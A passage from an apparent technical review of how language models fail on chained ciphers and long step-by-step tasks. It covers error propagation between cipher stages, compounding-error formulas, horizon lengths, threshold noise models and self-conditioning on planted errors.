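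DeepSeek-R1 made this kind of mistake when it swapped neighbouring letters in a rot-3 text, as described in the previous section. If the next stage is another fixed substitution, the letters stay swapped but are otherwise correct. If the next stage is a Vigenère cipher, both letters get the wrong shift. For example, if FOZ decodes to ACT, swapping its first two letters gives OFZ, which decodes to JTT.

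| Mistake in the string that a stage receives | Fixed substitution or reversal | Vigenère | Base64 decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong character | One wrong letter | One wrong letter | One or two wrong letters |
| One missing character | One missing letter | Nearly all later letters wrong | Nearly all later letters wrong |
| Two neighbours swapped | Two letters swapped | Usually two wrong letters | Up to three wrong letters |

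Shannon listed the spread of errors among the main criteria for judging a cipher, because a cipher that multiplies errors forces people to resend messages. In the autokey cipher, a mistake can spread even within one stage. The cipher works like a Vigenère, except that the key continues with the message itself. In Shannon's example, SENDSUPPLIES with the starting key COMET becomes USZHLMTCOAYH. Decoding the sixth letter requires the first letter of the plaintext, and decoding the eleventh requires the sixth. If a model decodes the first letter as T instead of S and makes no other mistake, it gets TENDSTPPLIFS, with errors in the first, sixth and eleventh places. In a plain substitution, no letter's decoding depends on any other letter.

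Errors can also arise when a model splits a string into pieces, handles each piece correctly and then joins the results. Reversing CATDOG in two halves gives TAC and GOD, which the model must also swap to get GODTAC. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, studied this kind of failure in simpler tasks, where they built answers to long problems out of answers to short ones. The sums 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105 are both correct, but joining their results gives 33105 for 1160 + 2245. The correct answer is 3405, because the 1 in 105 must be carried and added to 33. In another task, the longest run of identical symbols is four in 01111 and two in 11200, but joining the strings makes a run of six. Base64 is easier to divide because each group of four characters can be decoded separately, but a model that cuts the string within a group gets the bits wrong.

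### Why the intermediate string gives no warning

English has many patterns that help a reader notice and repair a wrong letter. Shannon called this *redundancy* and gave the example of the letter u, which writers could leave out after q because it always comes next. The intermediate string in a chained cipher has few such patterns. In the running example, the correct string after base64 is WDF. TDF would look just as likely, and the error would show only when the last stage turned it into CAQ.

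A letter substitution preserves the redundancy of English but moves it to other letters. In rot-3 text, for example, X follows T because U follows Q in the original. A model could learn such patterns from enough rot-3 text, and rot-13 text is common enough online that some models have probably learned its patterns. But each rule produces different patterns, and text that is both shifted and reversed is rarer than text that is only shifted.

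Some errors can be detected. Garbling V0RG produces byte 228, which can't be part of a message in capital letters, so a careful reader would know to go back. The ciphertext can also be checked, because a base64 group that encodes three capitals always begins with a letter from Q to W. Neither check catches the change from W to T, because T is also a valid letter.

When the plaintext looks wrong, the cause is hard to locate. The Q in C?Q could come from a misread base64 character, a mistake in the reversal or a wrong shift. The model can guess the intended word from its other letters, as GPT-4 did for many seven-letter words on the last line of its answers, but this works only if enough of those letters are correct.

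### String functions at depths one to five

The clearest measurements of accuracy at different depths come from small computer programs rather than ciphers. In *Debugging Code World Models*, Rahmani (2026) tested a *code world model*, which is trained to predict what a Python program does line by line. The model writes out the values of the program's variables after each line, so the result of one function is already in its context when it starts the next.

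The string functions included adding a prefix, putting a separator between letters, rotating a string, removing vowels and applying a shift cipher. Rahmani first tested 25 functions individually, ten times each, and kept the 15 that the model got right at least 90% of the time. Each program then applied randomly chosen functions to a string one after another, with 100 programs at each depth. Rahmani then rewrote the programs on which the model had failed, so that more of the intermediate values appeared as separate variables, and retested the model on them.

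| Functions applied in sequence | Correct answers | After rewriting the failed programs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.3% on average | not tested |
| 2 | 75% | 78% |
| 3 | 58% | 63% |
| 4 | 39% | 43% |
| 5 | 25% | 28% |

Accuracy falls much more steeply than it would if each function in a chain failed independently at the same rate as it does alone. In that case, about 79% of the five-function programs would be correct, but only 25% were. The single-function score is probably a little too high, because Rahmani picked the functions by their results on only ten attempts, but that can't explain a gap this large, so functions must fail more often in a chain than alone.

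Rahmani also composed functions on other kinds of data: true/false values, binary operations on numbers, ordinary arithmetic, single characters, lists, sets and dictionaries (tables of named values). At depth five, the model got all ten programs of each kind right. Rahmani concludes that the problem comes from how the model represents strings, not from composition itself.

Rahmani blames tokenization, which varies with the surrounding text. The separator "-." is a single token when it stands alone, but the tokenizer divides the string "a-.-.b" into five tokens, none of which is the token for "-.". When a program called for splitting this string at each "-.", the model left a stray hyphen in the result. Each function in a chain can change the string's tokens in this way, leaving the next function with an unfamiliar division of the text even when all the characters are correct.

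Results on ordinary programs fit this account. In CruxEval-O, a benchmark in which models predict the output of short Python functions, strings made up 46% of the answers but 73% of the model's wrong answers. Some of these errors are the kind that would ruin a later cipher stage. For one program that picked out digits and reversed them, the model gave 61452 instead of 641524, which is one digit short.

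The data types are hard to compare directly, though, because the non-string functions are much easier to combine. All five single-character functions shift the letter by a fixed amount, if leaving it alone counts as a shift of zero, so a chain of five is equivalent to one shift on one letter. Every chain of true/false functions either flips the value or leaves it alone. A string function has to produce a whole string, often a longer one than it received. Ten programs of each kind is also a small sample, since a model with a true accuracy of 75% would get all ten right about once in 18 tries. The combined result of 70 correct answers out of 70 across all seven kinds makes a high accuracy very likely, but on easier problems.

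Some of the string chains are also shorter than they look. Rahmani's sample program of depth three puts hyphens between the letters of "qgjucy" to make "q-g-j-u-c-y", then twice applies a function that makes characters alternately lower and upper case. The letters all fall on the lower-case positions and hyphens have no case, so the last two functions change nothing, and a model could get the program right by carrying out only the first. If many of the random programs contain functions that change nothing, the decline per useful function is even steeper than the table suggests.

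The model retried 203 failed programs after they were rewritten and got 15 right. Because it retried only failures, the scores could not go down, and some of the gain may be luck. Missing intermediate values therefore explain few of the errors. This would be expected if the main problem is turning one string into another, but the experiment did not test the tokenization account directly. A direct test would need a model that reads single characters, or strings of the same length and difficulty that differ only in how they split into tokens.

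### Chains with newer models and other tasks

Longer chains still lower the scores of much stronger models. *CodeWalk* (2026) asked models how a program's running time grows with the size of its input, for programs of one to ten stages. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 68.8% with one stage to 35.0% with ten, and Kimi K3 from 63.8% to 38.8%. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, fell from 53.8% with one stage to 3.8% with two. When it failed on two stages, it was almost always because it ran out of its allowance before answering.

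The stages of this task depend on each other much as they do in repeated base64. Sorting n items takes about n log n operations, but if the previous stage has produced n² items, sorting them takes about n² log n. A model that misjudges how much an early stage enlarges the data gets the input size wrong for every later stage. The larger models' decline is nevertheless gentler than the one in Rahmani's string test. The tasks are too different to say how much of that difference is due to the models, and a model can sometimes guess the right growth rate without a correct analysis.

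In *Playing Psychic* (2026), the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B could often handle the individual functions in a chain, but in harder tasks they failed to pass the output of one correctly to the next. They also fell into repetitive loops while keeping track of nested functions, and reached the token limit without an answer. The paper attributes this to limited "working memory", though that is more a description of the failures than a tested cause.

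A small model may be unable to chain even two short operations. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked when each skill appeared during the training of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The models had not been trained to reason step by step. They saw examples in the prompt and had to give the answer in exactly the right form. The tests included 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones built from them. In one composite task, *child* becomes *children* and then *nerdlihc*. In another, *hello* becomes *bonjour*, then BONJOUR, then RUOJNOB.

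Composite tasks that included a reversal usually scored zero throughout training. Twelve of the 38 composites end by writing a whole word backwards. When Liu and colleagues dropped the tasks whose scores hardly changed for one of their analyses, 26 remained, the number that removing those twelve would leave. Two other composites mention reversal but don't require it. The model has to give the first or last letter of the reversed word, which it can do by taking the last or first letter of the original, so these tasks too need fewer operations than their descriptions list.

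A model that can't reverse *children* will fail any chain that ends with that reversal, so the zeros can't show whether combining operations is difficult in itself. The order in which skills appeared is better evidence. In 54 of 76 cases, a composite appeared no earlier than the tasks it was built from. In 19 cases it appeared before one of them, and in three cases before both. Those three all involved taking a first letter. One possible reason is that the standalone version of that task used whole phrases such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composite versions used single words, which may have been easier to learn.

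### How little data there is on stacked ciphers

Very little published data covers stacked ciphers on harmless text. Benchmarks usually encipher each message once, so their scores don't measure what happens when the output of one cipher becomes the input of another. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025), for example, has 4,509 samples, 501 for each of nine methods, and CipherBank reports its results for each cipher separately.

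In an October 2025 blog post on how models handle individual characters, Tom Burkert tested models on a two-stage chain, with text encrypted in ROT20 and then encoded in base64. Burkert reported that the then-newest models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, could solve encoding and cipher tasks that earlier generations had failed.

The combination is a good choice because the model can't rely on memorized base64 for common words. A model may know that VGhl is the base64 form of "The", but rot-20 turns "The" into "Nby", and the model is far less likely to have memorized the base64 form of that, TmJ5. The two stages also can't be merged into one, so the model has to recover the shifted text before it can read the message. An informal test can show that a model is able to decode such a chain, but not how often it succeeds or how much the second stage reduces accuracy.

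Safety filters may be one reason for the lack of data. In *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, Sweigart (2026) sent four chatbots a harmless greeting in rot-13. Three decoded it, but a filter on Claude Opus 4.6 paused the conversation. Anthropic warns on its help page that base64 and other encoded text can trigger these filters. Counting such interruptions as wrong answers would underestimate what the model can do.

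A better test would put the same messages through one, two and three stages, leaving out chains that collapse into fewer stages. It would also measure each stage separately on the strings it receives in the chain, because a model's score for undoing rot-3 on English words is weak evidence of how well it will turn WDF back into TAC.

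## How small error rates add up over many steps

A model that takes a 40-letter message through three substitution tables, one letter at a time, makes 120 look-ups. If each look-up has a 99% chance of being right, the whole message has about a 30% chance of being right, because 0.99 to the power of 120 is about 0.30. With 99.9% accuracy per look-up, the chance rises to 89%.

### From step accuracy to horizon length

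Let p be the step accuracy, meaning the probability that the model does a step correctly when every step before it was correct. If p stays the same throughout, the probability of getting n steps right in a row is

task accuracy = pⁿ

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) includes a short proof that the accuracy of an n-step chain, pⁿ, is never more than exp(−εn), where ε is the error rate, 1 − p. The proof uses the fact that ln(1 − ε) is never more than −ε. The two are nearly equal when ε is small, so accuracy then depends on εn, the average number of errors per chain. A chain of 120 look-ups with a 1% error rate has an average of 1.2 errors, which gives an accuracy of about exp(−1.2), or 0.30.

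Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula round to find how long a chain can get before task accuracy falls to a chosen level s. Setting pⁿ equal to s and taking logarithms gives the horizon length:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Step accuracy | 50% horizon | 90% horizon | Accuracy over 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 1 step | 0.0003% |
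| 99% | 69 | 10 | 30% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 89% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 99% |

Cutting the per-step error rate by a factor of ten makes the horizon about ten times longer. Raising per-step accuracy from 80% to 90% adds fewer than four steps to the 50% horizon, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds more than 600. Sinha and colleagues argue that tests of short tasks therefore understate progress, since two models that score 99% and 99.9% on single steps look almost equally good. The horizon also depends on the required success rate s, and at 90% it is only about 15% as long as at 50%.

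### What the formula assumes

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, notes that the formula assumes a constant error rate, independent errors, and a model that never recovers from an error.

The probability of getting every step right is p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, where each factor is the probability of getting that step right after getting all the earlier ones right. This holds whether or not the errors are independent, and the product is pⁿ when every factor equals p. Sinha and colleagues found that models make more errors when their context already contains some, an effect called self-conditioning. This effect adds wrong steps after the first error, but it can't lower the probability of a perfect chain, because the chain has already failed by then.

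Whether errors make further errors more likely also affects how researchers should measure p. Sinha and colleagues count a step as correct if the model updates the state properly, even if the state was already wrong. If errors do make further errors more likely, the average over all steps includes the less accurate steps that follow a first mistake, so using it as p in pⁿ underestimates task accuracy.

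The assumption of no recovery can make a much bigger difference. Miranda proposes comparing pⁿ with a model in which a chain moves between a correct and an incorrect state. If a correct chain goes wrong with probability ε at each step, and a wrong one recovers with probability g, the probability of being correct after n steps is

g/(ε + g) + ε/(ε + g) × (1 − ε − g)ⁿ

If the error rate per step (ε) is 1% and the chance of correcting an existing error at each step (g) is 10%, accuracy after 120 steps is 91%, compared with 30% without correction, and it stays there in longer chains. If g is only 1%, accuracy is 54% after 120 steps and settles at 50%. Miranda is considering systems with a checker, such as a program that verifies each step of a proof. A chained cipher has no such checker unless someone adds one, and errors are hard to spot in its intermediate strings, so g is probably small until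 the plaintext appears.

### LeCun's case against token-by-token generation

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, popularized the formula in 2023 by using it to argue that the current kind of language model has no future. In his 2024 lecture slides, *Objective-Driven AI*, he defines an error as any token that takes the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which he called "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He was still calling such models "doomed" at a seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

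Under the formula, the probability of an error-free output approaches zero as the output gets longer for any fixed error rate, but how quickly depends on the rate. At one error per 10,000 tokens, the probability falls to 50% at 6,931 tokens, or about 5,200 English words. Training that halves the error rate roughly doubles this length, so the formula alone can't show that the useful limit is short.

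Critics also questioned whether errors are permanent. A commenter on the blog post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* pointed out that a model reasoning in writing can make a mistake and then correct it, so the probability of a wrong answer can fall as the text grows. OpenAI's o1-preview did this in the cipher example from the introduction, when it corrected its letter count. By LeCun's definition, its text had left the set of correct answers, unless that set includes answers with corrected mistakes. If it does, many wrong tokens don't count as errors, and ε is much smaller than the rate of visible mistakes.

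Another participant argued that if a model's probabilities differ at all from those of human writers, its texts become exponentially less likely to have come from a human as they get longer. The post's author replied that this doesn't make the texts incoherent or untrue. Resemblance to human writing is irrelevant for a cipher, since the rule determines the correct answer.

### A few risky tokens

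LeCun's argument also treats all tokens alike. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, divide them into k *key tokens*, which depend on distant context or on knowledge, and the remaining n − k, which local grammar and the preceding text largely determine. With error rates a for key tokens and b for the others, their two-rate model is

P(correct) ≈ (1 − a)ᵏ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

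If each of 1,000 tokens has a 1% error rate, the text has a 0.004% chance of being entirely correct. If only 90 of the tokens have that error rate and the rest are always correct, the chance is 40%.

How quickly accuracy falls depends on how k grows with the text's length, n. If k grows with the logarithm of n, accuracy falls as a power of n, which is much slower than exponential decline. If k grows with the square root of n, the rate of decline is between those two. If k stops growing, accuracy stops falling, provided b is close to zero.

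Arbuzov and colleagues' main evidence does not establish any of these three cases. They cite a finding that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context, and they expect this share to be stable. But a stable share means that twice as much text has twice as many key tokens. In the example, 2,000 tokens would include 180 key ones and have a 16% chance of being correct, so accuracy would still decline exponentially. They hypothesize that k grows more slowly than this. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k, a and b together on one benchmark, so they did not fit their curves to data.

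In a cipher, the number of hard decisions, k, grows with the amount of work. When a model writes "f to s", only the "s" requires decoding, and the other tokens are formatting. Doubling the length of the message doubles the number of letters to decode, as does doubling the number of stages if the model handles each stage separately. In a sequel, *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) accept that reliability remains hard to achieve when the number of hard decisions grows with the task.

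The sequel also divides key tokens into easy and hard ones. Some letters in a shift cipher may well be harder, such as those that wrap around the end of the alphabet. Suppose 24 of the 120 look-ups have a 5% error rate and the other 96 are always right. The average error rate is still 1%, and the chance of a perfect message is 29%, compared with 30% when the risk is spread evenly. Uneven risk within a message therefore makes almost no difference unless the number of hard steps grows more slowly than the message.

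The two-rate model is more useful for deciding what to count. If a model writes out the same decoding in more words, the extra tokens should add little risk. Arbuzov and colleagues reviewed several studies that reported steep declines and found that most varied the structure of the task, such as the number of facts to combine, rather than the number of tokens. The number of look-ups is therefore a better choice for n than the length of the transcript.

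### Noise that crosses a threshold

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) attribute the decline to noise in *attention* rather than to a separate chance of failure at each step. Attention lets a layer of the network draw on earlier tokens by taking a weighted sum of their contributions. To write the next element of a reversed list, a model needs one element of the original and should ignore the rest. Raju and Netrapalli suppose that the attention weights are slightly off, so the irrelevant elements add a little noise. A longer list adds more noise, and the model writes a wrong token once the noise exceeds a threshold.

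They turn this into a formula as follows:

1. The error in the network's internal numbers can point in q different directions, roughly one for each plausible wrong token.
2. Across all inputs of length c, the largest error made during an answer has a bell-curve distribution in each direction, with mean zero and variance σ²c². The variance grows with the square of c because the contributions of similar tokens tend to push the same way.
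3. The whole answer is correct if the total squared error, added up over the q directions, stays below a threshold τ².

The probability of that is

accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where r = qσ²/τ². The function γ(x, y), called the incomplete gamma function, is the integral of tˣ⁻¹e⁻ᵗ from t = 0 to t = y, and Γ(x) is the same integral taken to infinity. Only r and q have to be fitted to data. The product rc² is the average squared error divided by the squared threshold, so accuracy begins to collapse as c approaches 1/√r. The value of q determines how sharp the collapse is.

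With q = 2 the formula becomes simple enough to work out by hand:

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

The table compares this curve, with r = 0.0001, to a constant error rate that gives the same accuracy at c = 100.

| Length c | Threshold model, q = 2 | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | over 99.99% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
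| 2,000 | 0.25% | 0.01% |

The threshold model has a plateau of almost perfect accuracy, then a steeper fall and a longer tail. The plateau exists because noise below the threshold doesn't change which token the language model writes.

The tail follows from the formula. When c is large, y = q/(2rc²) is small, so e⁻ᵗ is close to 1 over the whole range of the integral and γ(q/2, y) is close to y^(q/2) divided by q/2. Accuracy is therefore proportional to y^(q/2), and hence to 1/c^q. With q = 2, doubling the length divides accuracy by about four. Raju and Netrapalli derive the same result in their appendix, but their main text gives an exponent twice as large.

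### Eight tasks and 200,000 prompts

Raju and Netrapalli tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all with reasoning on, using about 200,000 prompts. They usually gave each model 200 problems of each length and counted an answer as correct only if it contained no mistakes. The table shows the length 1/√r, calculated from their fitted values of r. At that length, the fitted accuracy is between 55% and 73%, depending on q.

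| Task, and what c counts | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list (elements) | 61 | 66 | 141 |
| Repeated multiplying and adding (rounds) | 102 | 45 | 132 |
| Largest sum with no two neighbours (elements) | 88 | 51 | 82 |
| Tower of Hanoi puzzle (moves) | 62 | 34 | 115 |
| Plain addition (digits) | 16 | 16 | formula fails |
| Addition by a set procedure (digits) | 24 | 32 | 21 |
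| Binary addition (digits) | 11 | 15 | 14 |
| Multiplication by 7,869 (digits) | 7 | 8 | 11 |

List reversal is the closest of these tasks to a cipher stage. The lists consist of single digits, and the model writes each one on its own line, so it never has to split a word into letters. Accuracy still falls with length. For DeepSeek R1, the fitted curve gives about 8% accuracy at 134 elements, the average length of a CipherBank message. The model scored 11% on reversal in CipherBank, but it also had to find the rule, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

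The curves fit most of the data well, although the curve for Flash overestimates accuracy on short lists. The formula fails completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Pro uses different methods for numbers of different lengths, which would produce an erratic pattern of errors. They then told the models to split each number into digits, reverse the digits, pair them up, add each pair and carry. Pro's results followed the curve when it used this procedure.

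That supports their explanation, but the fitted q for Pro was only 0.56, which makes little sense as a number of directions. The values of q for repeated multiplying and adding are also hard to interpret: 13.9 for Flash, 2.8 for DeepSeek R1 and 1.0 for Pro. All three models chose from the same small range of numbers, so it is unclear why one would have 14 times as many plausible wrong answers as another.

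The data also don't determine how the noise adds up. If the contributions of different tokens were independent, the variance would grow in proportion to c instead of c². Raju and Netrapalli found that this version fit about equally well on average, and they preferred c² because it gives smaller values of q that are easier to interpret. They also state that a constant error rate fits poorly, but they give no measure of how poorly. Their formula has two adjustable numbers and pⁿ has only one, so theirs should fit somewhat better in any case.

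The prompts for the Tower of Hanoi and several other tasks spelled out a complete procedure, and accuracy still collapsed on long problems, so not knowing the method can't have been the main cause there. Mistakes in carrying out the procedure would explain the collapse, whether or not they come from unfocused attention. A prompt that labels each digit with its place value made Flash more accurate at multiplication, as Raju and Netrapalli expected if unfocused attention is to blame.

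Noise can also build on itself. In *Limited Reasoning Space* (2026), existing noise grows by a fixed factor at each step while new noise joins it, and reasoning fails when the total passes a tolerance Ψ. The longest workable chain is then

N ≈ (1/2λ) × ln(1 + Ψ(e^(2λ) − 1)/σ²)

where λ is the rate of growth and σ² is the variance of the new noise. Once the noise is small, halving σ² adds only about ln(2)/(2λ) steps. With λ = 0.05 that is seven steps, whether the chain had 50 steps or 500. By contrast, halving a constant error rate doubles the horizon, so the choice of model has a large effect on what improved training can be expected to achieve.

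### The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark

Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, fitted the simpler formula, pⁿ, to chains of 5 to 50 steps in three kinds of task:

- **Grid.** The model rotates a 3 × 3 grid of numbers, swaps its corners and shifts its rows.
- **Variables.** Seven variables hold different digits, and the model shifts the values around or changes them by arithmetic.
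- **Relations.** Ten agents form alliances and rivalries. After each new one, the model must work out all the relationships that follow from it.

Five models each attempted 40 problems at each of ten lengths in every task, or 6,000 attempts in total. Chapra and colleagues then estimated a single step accuracy for each model and task:

| Fitted step accuracy | Grid | Variables | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
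| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.9% | 98.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93.0% | 95.0% | 73.6% |
| DeepSeek (deepseek-chat) | 92.4% | 95.5% | 68.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63.4% | 76.7% | too low to estimate |
| GPT-4o mini | 68.8% | 63.4% | too low to estimate |

All five models date from 2024 or early 2025, and Chapra and colleagues had no access to dedicated reasoning models such as o1 or DeepSeek-R1. The results are therefore better evidence of how accuracy falls with more steps than of what current models can do.

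For Claude on the relations task, a step accuracy of 86.3% gives a 50% horizon of 4.7 steps, which is shorter than any chain in the benchmark. At five steps the fit predicts 48% accuracy, but Claude got only 35%. That result alone would imply a step accuracy of 81% and a horizon of 3.3 steps.

Chapra and colleagues write that the formula fits all three tasks without exception. Claude's scores at different lengths suggest otherwise:

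| Steps | Grid: actual (fitted) | Variables: actual (fitted) | Relations: actual (fitted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% (69%) | 98% (94%) | 35% (48%) |
| 10 | 25% (48%) | 90% (88%) | 5% (23%) |
| 20 | 8% (23%) | 68% (77%) | 0% (5%) |
| 30 | 10% (11%) | 58% (68%) | 8% (1%) |
| 40 | 8% (5%) | 58% (59%) | 3% (under 1%) |
| 50 | 10% (3%) | 55% (52%) | 5% (under 1%) |

A constant error rate describes the variables task reasonably well. In the other two tasks, accuracy at first falls faster than it would at a constant error rate, then stops falling. With 40 problems per length, a single score can easily be off by ten points, but the same pattern appears in both tasks.

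Correct answers reached through wrong steps probably explain part of it. The models had to write out the state after every step, and Chapra and colleagues found that 14.5% of correct answers came after at least one wrong state. For Claude, the share was 8% on variables, 21% on the grid and 56% on relations. They examined 20 such cases from the relations task and found no valid alternative route to the answer, so they consider these answers lucky guesses.

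Such guesses raise the fitted step accuracy because they count as successes, and they matter most in long chains, where genuine successes are rare. The written states also suggest that 86.3% is too high for relations. With a constant error rate of 13.7%, the first mistake in a long chain would come at step 7.3 on average, but in Claude's failed attempts the average was step 4.3. Some of those chains had only five steps, which lowers the average, but they were a small minority.

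### Telling the curves apart

Short chains require the least data to distinguish a constant error rate from the threshold model. In the earlier comparison, a constant error rate gives 89% accuracy at 25 steps, and the threshold model gives almost 100%. Out of 100 such chains, about 11 should fail with a constant error rate and none with the threshold model. Long chains require far more data, since even the threshold model would produce only about ten correct answers from 4,000 chains of 2,000 steps.

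Some published results show a plateau like the one in the threshold model. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini solved every algebra problem with up to four dependent steps and none with five or more. The paper attributes the pattern to compounding errors, using a 5% error rate per step as an example, but that rate would still leave accuracy at 77% after five steps and 54% after twelve. However, scores such as 25% and 50% at neighbouring lengths suggest that each length had only a few problems.

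*How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports that a reasoning model's error rate rose from about 0.04% at depth 3 to 0.78% at depth 7, and describes this as multiplicative accumulation. But a constant error rate per step would have raised the total only to about 0.09%, because errors this small grow almost in proportion to the number of steps. The threshold curve with q = 2 would give 24%, which is far too high. Deeper problems may also have been harder in other ways.

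Near-perfect scores on long chains are evidence of high step accuracy only if a model can't get them by guessing. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) gave 16 open-weight models chains of up to 128 deductions of the form "if A then B". Most models stayed close to 100%, which would require a step accuracy above 99.9%. But the correct answer was always "True", so a model could get full marks without following the chain. When a statement contradicting the chain was added and the expected answer was "Indeterminate", models without reasoning training scored almost zero. The prompt hadn't told them to use that label for contradictions, so this doesn't prove they were guessing before.

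Researchers would learn more from the position of the first mistake than from the final score. At each step, they can measure what fraction of the chains that are still correct go wrong. With a constant error rate, that fraction is the same at every step and in chains of every length. In the threshold model, the whole input adds noise, so the tenth element of a reversed list should be wrong more often when the list has 400 elements than when it has 100. Adding irrelevant text to a short chain should also increase errors. When Islam and colleagues added up to 128 irrelevant rules to a four-step chain, only some models got worse, but here too the answer was always "True".

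Rahmani's string programs, described in the previous section, allow only a rough check of whether the error rate is constant, because the data consist of final scores. With a constant error rate, each added function would multiply accuracy by the same factor. The actual factors were 0.79, 0.77, 0.67 and 0.64. The decline suggests a rising error rate, but with about 100 programs at each depth, the differences could be due to chance.

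Averaging over easy and hard problems can also hide a constant error rate. Suppose a model has 99.9% step accuracy on half of its messages, which use a familiar cipher, and 98% on the other half. Its overall accuracy is 49% at 120 steps and 40% at 240. A single constant rate that gives 49% at 120 steps would give only 24% at 240. Overall accuracy falls more slowly than a single rate predicts, even though each half follows pⁿ exactly, because the messages still correct after 120 steps are mostly the easy ones. Researchers can avoid this problem by fitting each cipher separately.

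## Why later steps fail more often than earlier ones

A constant error rate per step is enough to make long chains fail, but in many tests the rate also rises as the chain goes on. Experiments point to four causes. The text the model must read gets longer, its own mistakes accumulate in that text, it loses values it has to carry forward, and it writes less reasoning per item when there are many items. Later steps can also be harder in themselves. For example, when a model reverses a 40-letter string, it copies the first letter of its output from one place back and the last letter from 79 places back.

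### A running total

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn (one message and one reply), the user names a word, and the model must look up its number, add it to the running total and report the result. If *apple* stands for 40 and *chair* for −15, the correct replies to *apple*, *chair* and *apple* are 40, 25 and 65.

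Seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, did the task without writing reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns, which implies an average step accuracy of at most about 95.5%. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones that did just as well on the first.

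Accuracy on the first turn is a poor guide to accuracy on later turns, because the total starts at zero and the first reply is just a number from the dictionary. From the second turn on, the model must also add, and by turn 15 the total usually has three digits. Sinha and colleagues tested the parts separately and found that models were nearly perfect over long runs at looking up numbers and at adding two given numbers. Accuracy declined slowly when models were given each number but had to keep the total themselves, and much faster in the full task. They conclude that the main difficulty is updating the total while also looking up numbers.

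### Histories with planted errors

The accuracy of individual turns also fell over time. Each update was scored separately, so mistakes carried forward from earlier turns don't fully explain the decline.

To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with their own, making a chosen share of the totals wrong. They then compared the model's accuracy at turn 100 across histories with different shares of errors. Every history had the same number of turns, so any difference in accuracy must come from the errors.

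Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to the longer context, though larger totals may also have contributed. Accuracy fell further as they planted more errors in the history, an effect they call self-conditioning.

Three larger models, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but planted errors still made them less accurate. One possible reason is that next-token prediction trains a model to continue a text in the way it began, so a long run of wrong totals makes another wrong total more likely. The same ability lets a model pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, and larger models are better at it.

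*Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of small models that call software tools, found direct copying of this kind. Leaving a failed call and its error message in the transcript made all six models more likely to write exactly the same call again. The log-probability of the call rose by an average of 17.38, which is equivalent to multiplying its probability by about 35 million, though from a tiny starting value. When the software always picked the most likely token, the models wrote the failed call word for word in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the call in the text, whatever the error message said.

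Length and earlier errors also have separate effects in longer writing. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026), changing the correctness of a model's earlier text changed the accuracy of what it wrote next. With correctness held fixed, accuracy still fell as the text got longer.

As noted in the previous section, self-conditioning can't lower task accuracy, so it doesn't explain why Qwen3-32B fell below 50% within 15 turns. But it affects how much of the chain goes wrong after the first mistake, and so how close a failed answer is to the correct one.

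### What written reasoning changes

With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models no longer self-conditioned. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for right answers rather than likely continuations, so it may make the model less likely to copy its earlier mistakes. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each new answer more independently.

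The models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, which fits the second explanation. Sinha and colleagues also removed old turns from the context of models without reasoning, and those models became more accurate too, which fits the same explanation. Reasoning may therefore protect a model by leading it to disregard its old mistakes, without making it immune to them.

That distinction matters for ciphers because a model usually decodes a message in one long reply, with all its earlier work still in context. The Qwen3 result therefore doesn't show that a reasoning model will ignore a wrong letter it wrote fifty lines earlier in the same chain of thought. Models that wrote out steps only because the prompt told them to still self-conditioned.

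Correct steps may help later ones in the same way that errors harm them. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to write eight moves of a puzzle at a time and found that when the first move was right, accuracy stayed high over the rest. This may partly be a selection effect, since the first move is more likely to be correct in an easy stretch of the puzzle.

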